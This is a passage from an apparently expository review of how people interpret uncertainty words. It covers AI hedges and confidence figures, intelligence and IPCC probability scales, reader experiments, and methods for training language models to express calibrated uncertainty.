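Most people still thought the hedges were informative. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the two hedged groups said it had trouble with the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. People did not learn during the task which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the hedges were random.

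### What readers think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

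In the first experiment, readers saw the models' ordinary explanations. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

In the second experiment, the team had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely, but it also rose with length. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". The added length did not help readers judge which answers were right.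 Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. A long explanation may therefore partly undo the effect of a hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most readers did not know the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

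Informative hedges did not improve people's answers here because people had nothing better to switch to. The hedges might have been valuable if readers could have asked an expert or left a question blank. In the medical experiment, even uninformative hedges improved people's answers because people could search the web.

The strength of a hedge also matters a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may come down to four judgements. The gap between the weakest and strongest phrases is far too large to explain this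 way.

### Readers in other languages

People may pay less attention to hedges in a language where hedging is more common. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, with only the opening words of an AI's answer to each. They chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves.

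The team took those openings from answers that models gave to a different set of questions when asked to express their certainty. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, as one would expect if frequent hedging weakens each hedge. But they also relied more on confidently worded answers in Japanese, so they may have discounted expressions of certainty and uncertainty alike, or found the Japanese answers more credible. One language is also too few to establish a pattern.

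Rathi and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4o's confident wording would mislead people by multiplying how often people relied on such wording by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used it. The result was about 7.5% in English (66% × 11%) and about 11.7% in Japanese (79% × 15%). Because these figures cover only confidently worded answers, which GPT-4o probably gave less often in Japanese, they do not show that Japanese speakers would be misled more often overall.

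People also don't always rely on an answer in proportion to how confident it sounds. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, Japanese readers gave the strongest expressions lower numbers than other readers did, whereas in Rathi's study, Japanese speakers relied more on strong expressions. The two studies used different phrases and kinds of participants, but their results are compatible because a reader can think an answer sounds only moderately sure and still decide not to look it up.

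Terranova and colleagues also probably understate how much readers disagree. The average range that readers gave for an expression was 22 points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi, but the team had first excluded raters who gave a very confident expression a minimum below 40% or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. That removed three of the ten Hindi raters and two of the ten Chinese. Some of those raters were no doubt careless, but some chatbot users are too.

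The models' own confidence, averaged over all the ways of measuring it, was also significantly better calibrated in English than in any of the other six languages except French. A hedge that works well in an English test could therefore fail in Hindi because the model's confidence is less well calibrated, because readers interpret the phrase differently, or both.

### Whether readers learn a source's habits

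Readers who deal with one source for long enough could learn to correct for how it hedges, as people do with each other. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, found that listeners adjust to how a particular speaker uses "might" and "probably". In a follow-up, *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, they found that listeners formed separate expectations for different speakers.

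Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn what an AI's numerical confidence figures mean. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a simple visual question with a confidence figure, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out if it was. The AI was right half the time and the question gave no clue to when, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the confidence figures related to accuracy.

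| The AI's stated confidence | Judgements right, first 10 rounds | Judgements right, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, but had more difficulty when its confidence was reversed. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people had still not learned the pattern by the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

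Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI states a confidence of $c$, the reader's own estimate $v$ that the answer is right is

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the reader's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how much weight the reader gives to the stated confidence. A reader with $w = 0$ ignores it. After each round, $b$ and $w$ change in proportion to how surprising the result was. At the start, people typically took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI took it to mean about 13%.

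Neither this experiment nor the medical one included a source that hedged everything, so they do not directly show whether readers would learn to discount its hedges. The formula suggests that readers would. If a source calls every answer "70% likely", $c$ never changes, and the reader can learn only how often the source is right overall. If it is right 90% of the time, the reader should eventually treat every answer as 90% likely and ignore the hedge.

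That kind of learning would be slower with a real chatbot. The figures in the experiment were so informative that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If hedges were as rare and as weakly linked to errors as those in *Wrong with Confidence*, a reader would have to check about 115 answers to have even a 50% chance of telling that link from luck. Most users check far fewer, and the meaning of a hedge can change with the subject or the next version of the model.

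Without feedback, people often fail to notice when an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence figure. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the mismatch. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 when its confidence was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

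### False alarms in weather warnings

Researchers have studied repeated needless warnings most closely in weather forecasting, where people may stop responding after too many false alarms (the "cry wolf" effect). *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and the share of its recommendations that proved unnecessary varied between groups.

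In a study of 354 people, a high rate of false alarms made participants less likely to follow the advice and worse at deciding. InsuranceNewsNet's press release on the study, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, described the effect as moderate and the finding as the first controlled evidence of its kind.

Other results from the experiment count against a simple version of the theory. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly did not significantly change compliance or decision quality. A very low rate also led to poor decisions, presumably because an aid that seldom gives a false alarm misses more freezes. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn note that people probably ignore real warnings for many reasons, so false alarms cannot explain every failure to take shelter.

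The parallel with hedges is imperfect because a false alarm is easy to recognise. A town that salts its roads after a warning knows by morning whether it needed to. A reader told that a bridge "possibly" opened in 1932 has to look up the date to find out more, and even if the date is right, "possibly" was not false. Readers who never check may therefore go on heeding useless hedges for longer than a town would heed useless warnings, but those who check often and keep finding the hedged answers right are in much the same position as the town.

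Users can also normally compare a warning with its absence. Even an aid with many false alarms gives no warning on some nights, and its users learn something from those nights. The closest equivalent of blanket hedging would be an aid that recommended salt every night of the year.

### Whether blanket caveats protect readers

One defence of blanket caveats is that people trust chatbots too much, so anything that lowers trust protects them. The medical experiment offers some support for this. Random hedges raised participants' accuracy, and first-person hedges may have made people warier of answers without a hedge. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges.

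But lower reliance is different from better-placed reliance. A reader relies less if they accept fewer answers of every kind. Their reliance is better placed if the gap widens between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Kim and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the questions that the system got right and wrong, which makes it possible to compare the two:

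| Answers people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

Within each hedged group, a hedge lowered agreement with both right and wrong answers, and lowered it a little more for wrong ones, presumably because people who searched could find out that the AI was wrong. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and people agree with $R$ of its right answers and $W$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

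$$aR+(1-a)(1-W)$$

The AI in the experiment was right half the time ($a = 0.5$), so avoiding a wrong answer counted as much as accepting a right one. With a more accurate AI, it matters more when hedges lead people to reject right answers. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong, so it would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 74%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, an impersonal hedge placed at random would lower people's accuracy by about 9 points and a first-person one by about 2.

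These figures are rough. The team described this part of the analysis as exploratory, and people might respond differently to a system they knew to be accurate. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that first-person hedges may have made people more cautious about plain answers. Still, it suggests that a caveat which protects users of an unreliable system could hurt users of a reliable one, even if both groups react to it in the same way.

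The experiment also does not quite test blanket caveats, because half of the answers had no hedge. Hedging all eight might have had less effect, since the hedges would not have distinguished one answer from another. And with only eight questions and no feedback, people had no time to get used to the hedges. The defence of blanket caveats depends on people continuing to heed them, but people who can check the answers will tend to learn to ignore them.

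More accurate warnings about a system can also make people rely on it less without helping them judge when to rely on it. In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted less bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, because they had lost trust in its answers as well as its confidence figures. They seem to have treated its overconfidence as a reason to doubt the AI in general, when they only needed to adjust the figures. Results with the AI did not significantly improve.

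More detailed warnings do not necessarily solve this either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing people where a language model was unsure. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments increased agreement with the AI without helping people find its errors. Marking it on the relations between things in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, but not to agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. A developer who measured only agreement would have missed the fall in checking, and checking is what made even random hedges useful in the medical experiment.

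## What fixed vocabularies achieve among people

Readers misjudge hedges partly because nobody has told them what the words mean. One remedy is a fixed vocabulary, a short published list of probability words, each assigned a numerical range. Kent drew one up after the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia. US and British intelligence agencies and the United Nations' climate panel use such lists today.

A fixed list of uncertainty words could bring four gains, and it can bring some without the others. Writers could come to mean the same thing by a word, and readers could come to understand what the writers meant. Anyone could check how often the writers had been wrong. Claims marked with different words could also turn out to be true at clearly different rates, which would improve resolution.

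### Kent's table

Kent worked on the table with Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the Board of National Estimates. They began with 11 phrases and tried to attach odds to each, but soon gave up. Their evidence was too poor to support such fine distinctions, and readers would not have noticed them anyway. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty:

| Phrase | Central figure | Range |
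|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

The table has small gaps, so an analyst who put something at 15% had no phrase for it. Kent was also not strict about the figures. In a note to readers under the table, he explained "unlikely", a synonym of "probably not", as about one chance in four.

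"Possible" had no band of its own, and the first rule Kent and Foster agreed on was that nobody should modify it. Kent explained this with a ten-horse race. It is possible for any of the horses to win, even the one with three legs, though the odds against that one are overwhelming. Calling a win possible gives no odds, and a writer who adds "serious" or "distinct" hints at odds without stating them, as happened in the Yugoslav estimate.

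Using only five phrases would have made writers' prose unbearable, so Kent accepted synonyms. "Virtually certain" and "highly likely" could stand for "almost certain", and "likely" for "probable". The list kept growing. Kent remembered "we believe" as coming from General Smith, then head of the CIA, and by 1964 "we think" and "we expect" were gaining acceptance. Kent hoped there would not be many more, but asked who would tell the head of the agency that a phrase he had just written was not allowed.

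A few of Kent's colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and others wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Some laughed at it, and some senior people never bothered to find out what it was. The most reasoned resistance came from colleagues whom Kent called "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to be free to write that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in mind, or that it was "distinctly possible". Kent replied that such phrases suggest odds the writer has no evidence for, and that the writer should delete the adverbs or the whole sentence.

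Kent accepted, but deplored, the poets' argument that many readers are poets too and will take away only a general impression, however precisely the writer chooses the words. After Foster left, Kent stopped trying to get an agreed vocabulary and nagged colleagues one at a time instead.

### The US, UK and climate scales

US intelligence agencies eventually got an official list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The list divides probability into seven bands and has two interchangeable sets of terms for them, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets, because a reader might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. Analysts who do mix them must add a note explaining that the two sets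 are equivalent. Later amendments did not change the bands.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains Britain's current list, the Probability Yardstick, which also has seven bands, with small gaps between them. British analysts use the words without numbers in their judgements to avoid seeming too precise.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 195 governments. Its scale for expressing uncertainty comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The guidance is still in use. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for two workshops in February 2026, cites it as the basis for how authors qualify their findings.

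| Term | Kent (1964) | US (2015) | UK (2025) | IPCC (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to just under 100% | 99–100% |
| Very or highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | none | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very or highly unlikely | none | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
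| Lowest term | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–5% | 0–1% |

The four lists define "likely" differently. A 60% chance is "likely" on the US and British lists, "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, and "about even" on Kent's. An 85% chance is "likely" on Kent's list and the IPCC's, "very likely" on the US one, and "highly likely" on the British one. Only chances between 66% and 75% are "likely" on all four lists. A reader who has learned one list can therefore misread a report that follows another.

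The IPCC's bands also overlap, which the intelligence bands do not. "Likely" covers everything from 66% up, so an outcome with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Most readers would probably assume that an author who wrote "likely" was ruling out 97%, since "very likely" would have told them more, but the official definition doesn't rule it out.

The British list breaks Kent's rule about "possible" by using "realistic possibility" for chances of 40% to just under 50%. The phrase is clear enough when the yardstick is printed beside it, but a reader without the yardstick is in the same position as the State Department official who had to ask Kent what "serious possibility" meant.

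### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

All three current lists come with a second scale for how good the evidence is, because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone planning a year ahead would want to know how easily new information could change the probability.

On the British scale, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the sources, the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. They must also say where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, if they can, what would reduce it. The IPCC has five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far the experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

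That rule is hard to follow because, in everyday English, having high confidence in a claim means thinking it is very probably true. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the evidence for a 70% chance is thin, or that an attack isn't very likely.

US intelligence agencies have struggled for years with how to express confidence in their judgments. A research paper that the National Intelligence University completed in 2019, and ODNI released in 2024, traces the history. The October 2002 estimate, which wrongly stated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, gave confidence levels without explaining them. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, told analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so each agency made up its own criteria. Senior officials complained that they could not follow assessments that put a likelihood and a confidence level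 in one sentence. In 2013 the deputy director Robert Cardillo told the staff who prepared national estimates and the president's daily briefing to separate the two. The 2015 directive made this a general rule by forbidding analysts to combine them in the same sentence.

Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences did not end the confusion between them, and agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018. One cause may be that the two scales are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University illustrates this with two invented forecasts. Analysts can sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this judgement, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence, because poor evidence does not justify near certainty. Readers are wrong to treat confidence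 as a kind of probability, but they are right to infer something about one from the other.

The IPCC avoids some of this by generally using likelihood words only for findings with high confidence, and then not stating the confidence. Before 2010, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), one working group used mostly likelihood and another mixed likelihood with confidence. Anyone who read both groups' volumes of the same report had to learn two systems.

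### Whether readers use the definitions

The experiments on climate reports suggest that Kent's poets were right about readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

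One of the four groups saw only the sentences. The second had studied the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it with a click. The third saw the official numerical range beside each probability word, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

Budescu and colleagues counted an answer as consistent with the IPCC's definition only if the person's whole range fell inside the official one:

| Term | Consistent, no definitions | Consistent, table one click away |
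|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test. A person who thought "likely" meant 60% to 90% would fail it, and most answers did overlap with the official range. But the best estimates were also consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the table only partly corrected this. Over half of the people with the table gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%.

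Most people also put some of the words in the wrong order. The group without definitions made an average of 1.8 such errors per person, and having the table hardly helped. People agree fairly well about which word is stronger when surveys present the words on their own, but they seem to agree less when each word comes in a sentence about a different subject, such as sea levels or tropical storms.

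The IPCC revised its guidance partly in response to this experiment, according to *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World post by a researcher who later worked with Budescu's team. The 2010 version recommends that authors give a range such as 90% to 95% instead of a word when they know enough to do so, but it does not require a range beside every word.

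A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), used 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, counted almost 11,000 valid responses. Everyone read eight IPCC sentences. Half the design copied the real reports, with words in the text and a separate table of definitions. In the other half, the range appeared beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

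| Term | Estimates within the official range, separate table | Estimates within the official range, numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

When "very likely" appeared without numbers, most people took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. In every sample, people interpreted the official terms as closer to the middle of the scale than they were defined. Adding numbers beside the words roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme terms. It also helped people tell the terms apart and made interpretations more similar across languages. This matters for the IPCC because its reports go to every government, and the same phrase can mean different things in translation. *Lost in translation?*, an earlier comparison, found that British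 readers departed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers departed much further and varied more.

Even so, more than 60% of the people who were shown "greater than 90%" gave some other figure. Some may not have been paying attention. Others may have given their own opinion about heat waves, although the question asked for the authors'.

Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested different ways of presenting the US intelligence scale to 924 people online. One group saw the range in brackets after each word, a second could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by hovering over the word, and a fourth got no definitions. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Interpretations matched the official scale 66% of the time with the brackets and 32% without definitions. The result fits the climate experiments and suggests that people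 rarely look up a word they think they understand, even when doing so takes little effort.

Budescu proposes another remedy, changing the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu's team asked Americans what the four terms meant to them in daily life and set new boundaries from the answers. With these boundaries, about 40% of estimates from Britain and Australia fell within the right band, compared with 26% with the official boundaries. The British government says it chose the terms and ranges in its own yardstick to match what an average reader would understand.

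The IPCC's "very likely" covers only 10 percentage points, and ordinary readers use the phrase much more loosely. Widening the band would raise the consistency rate, because more readers would land inside it, but they would learn less from the phrase, because authors could use it for both a 78% chance and a 98% chance. Printing the number avoids this trade-off, which is probably why Budescu recommends always showing a range and letting authors narrow it. An author with good evidence could write "likely (65% to 75%)" even if the default range for "likely" were 60% to 85%.

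### What coarse words lose

Even a reader who has memorized the definitions loses some information, because each term covers a range of probabilities. Under the US standard, an analyst writes "likely" for both a 56% chance and a 79% chance, and the reader cannot tell from the word which one the analyst meant.

It is possible to work out how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose an analyst's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the reader takes each word to mean the middle of its band. If band $i$ has a width of $w_i$ (0.25 for a band of 25 points), then

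$$\text{share of resolution lost} = \sum_i w_i^3$$

With three equal bands, the loss is 3 × (1/3)³, or 11%. With the seven US bands, it is about 4% if the outer two are extended to 0% and 100%. Four-fifths of that loss comes from "likely" and "unlikely", which are each 25 percentage points wide.

The calculated loss of 4% is only a rough guide, because real forecasts are not spread evenly. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the loss on 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each forecast as if the forecaster had been limited to a few verbal categories, including the ones recommended to US analysts, and scored it again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities, questions about the near future, or one method of scoring.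 The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore contained real information, contrary to what people who refuse to give numbers usually claim.

A small average loss matters a great deal for some decisions. An official who ought to prepare for an attack whenever its chance exceeds 25% can't tell whether to prepare when an American analyst calls the attack "unlikely", because the word covers 20% to 45%. If the word had its British range of 25% to 35%, the official would know to prepare. At the bottom of the scale, the US term "remote" covers both 1% and 5%, and a fivefold difference in the risk of a disaster can be worth a lot of money.

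Misunderstanding usually adds more error than rounding, though. If the correct probability is 95% and a reader takes the author's "very likely" to mean 70%, the expected squared error rises by 0.25², or about 0.06. In the simple case above, rounding to the US bands adds about 0.003 on average. An organisation that can make only one change should therefore print the numbers already in its list rather than add more bands.

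This assumes that analysts can produce meaningful numbers, which intelligence services have often doubted. In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began a trial of putting percentages on judgements in two of its main series of reports, according to an article published by the CIA. A letter beside each percentage showed how far the analyst trusted the sources. The agency dropped the trial, although some of its later reports still used percentages or chances out of ten.

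The best evidence that intelligence analysts can judge probabilities accurately is *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened, using a numerical probability for each. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished events that happened from those that did not. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so the analysts had not used the middle of the scale to avoid committing themselves.

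The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified, and the gap was larger for hard questions and for those that mattered more to policy, as one would expect if analysts worry more about being blamed for an important mistake. Mandel and Barnes later removed much of the underconfidence by adjusting the numbers to fit the record, which was possible only because the analysts had given numbers and used them consistently. One country's record does not show that every service would do as well, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that numbers in this kind of work are meaningless.

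### What a list secures by itself

A published list defines a word but doesn't make anybody use it that way, and the evidence that writers do is weaker than the evidence about readers. One writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the US scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that analysts seldom consult it. The writer recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely, and thinks it would have been enough for the customer to know that it was "likely, and more than probable". "Likely" and "probable" mean the same thing on the official scale, so the writer, who evidently knows the scale well, still uses the words in a private sense, as Kent's colleagues did.

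To agree on what a word means, writers also need to compare their estimates before they choose it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member of a team write down their own judgement before the discussion starts, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. If the Board of National Estimates had done this in 1951, it would have seen before publication that its members' estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. A fixed vocabulary would have helped the board describe this disagreement, but members who only had to approve a text could still have approved "probable" with different odds in mind.

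Readers agree much more on what uncertainty words mean when a numerical definition follows each word in brackets, though they may then be relying mostly on the numbers. Listing the definitions in an appendix or behind a link makes little difference.

A fixed list of probability words contributes most to accountability, since nobody can test a word until it has a number or a range. Testing also requires an outcome that someone can look up for each claim, and somebody to keep the record. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), judgements should contain a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe, so that events can prove them wrong. If an American analyst calls 40 events "likely", between 22 and 32 of them should happen, give or take a few by chance, so if 38 happen, the analyst has been too cautious.

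That last conclusion cannot be drawn on the IPCC's scale, because "likely" means anything from 66% to 100%. An author whose "likely" findings all turned out to be true would have made no error. The definition of "likely" therefore can't be used to show that an author claimed too little, although the scale can be used to show that an author claimed too much. The IPCC's guidance does tell authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, and it allows them to state a finding as plain fact where the evidence is overwhelming. But applying those instructions is a matter of judgement, and the scale's numerical ranges don't enforce them.

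Resolution is the gain a list is least able to provide. A list limits how many distinctions a writer can express, but it doesn't ensure that the writer makes any. Suppose an analyst makes 100 forecasts, half on easy questions, where 90% come true, and half on hard ones, where 50% do. The analyst has never learned to tell them apart, so he gives each forecast about a 70% chance and calls it "likely", and 70 of the 100 come true.

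That figure is inside the band for "likely" on all four scales, so the analyst has used an approved word in its approved sense. Like the blanket speaker who called every answer 70% likely, the analyst is perfectly calibrated but gives readers no way to tell the forecasts apart. A colleague who recognised the easy questions could have called 50 of the forecasts "very likely" and given the other 50 "a roughly even chance", both terms from the same US list. Those words would give readers 0.15 bits of information per forecast, compared with zero for the analyst's.

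To catch this, an auditor would have to check more than calibration, for example by sorting the forecasts by subject or counting how often the analyst uses each word. A count alone would be poor evidence, because some analysts work on questions where nearly everything really is about 70% likely, but it would show where to look. The National Intelligence University noticed a similar pattern on the confidence scale, where analysts seemed to choose "moderate" in most of their reports. "Moderate" is an approved term with official criteria, but a reader who sees it in nearly every report learns very little from it.

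## Teaching models a consistent vocabulary

A published list doesn't make analysts follow it, but developers can train a language model to choose particular words. Most methods for doing this follow the same steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim, usually by sampling more answers and counting how many contradict it.
2. Look up that confidence in a table of words.
3. Insert the word into the sentence.
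4. Train the model on thousands of answers hedged in this way, so that it learns to hedge without the extra sampling.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, based their table on the human averages that Vogel and colleagues had pooled:

| Confidence | Word |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
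| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, that Ada Holm designed it and that it cost £2 million. The developer samples ten more answers. None contradicts the date, four name another designer and seven give another cost, so the confidence in the three claims is 100%, 60% and 30%. With the words from the table, the answer becomes: "It is certain that the bridge opened in 1932. It is likely that Ada Holm designed it. It is unlikely that it cost £2 million."

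The procedure doesn't check whether the claims are true. Some methods add this check by comparing the model's confidence with known answers before choosing the word.

### Early versions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They labelled each answer with the model's accuracy on that type of problem, either as a percentage or as one of five words from "lowest" to "highest", each covering 20 percentage points. This taught the model which types of problem were hard for it, but could not teach it to recognise an easy problem of a hard type, such as 10 × 10 among two-digit multiplications.

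The results on new types of problem were mixed. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, GPT-3's stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for giving the same confidence every time (lower is better). On multiplication and division, GPT-3's percentages scored 0.155 and constant confidence scored 0.153, so the training gave no advantage.

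Words worked about as well as numbers, and meaningless labels worked slightly better than words such as "lowest". A developer can apparently train a model to use almost any label for a given level of confidence. The ordinary meaning of the word matters because the reader has to understand it.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's calibration by the forecasts readers make from its text. Suppose a doctor reads a model's notes on many patients and forecasts each diagnosis. If the doctor's forecasts are calibrated, the model is linguistically calibrated for that doctor. It may not be for a colleague who understands "fairly sure" differently. This definition suits long texts because nobody has to decide which claims each hedge covers.

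To train Llama 2 7B this way, Band and colleagues first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one, with hedges that reflected how many of the paragraphs made each claim. After learning from such summaries, Llama 2 wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. It was −0.5 for a probability of 60% and −4.6 for 1%, so the model got a very low reward for text that made the reader sure of something false.

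In evaluations by people and by language models, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions, biomedical questions and biographies, none of which were part of the training. This is good evidence of transfer, but it comes from one small model that is long out of date.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

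Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. In October 2025, they reported results for three open models, OLMo 2 in two sizes and Tülu 3 8B. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, added hedges to the answers using the table, and trained the models on the results. The method needs no answer key, because the hedges depend only on how well a model's answers agree with each other.

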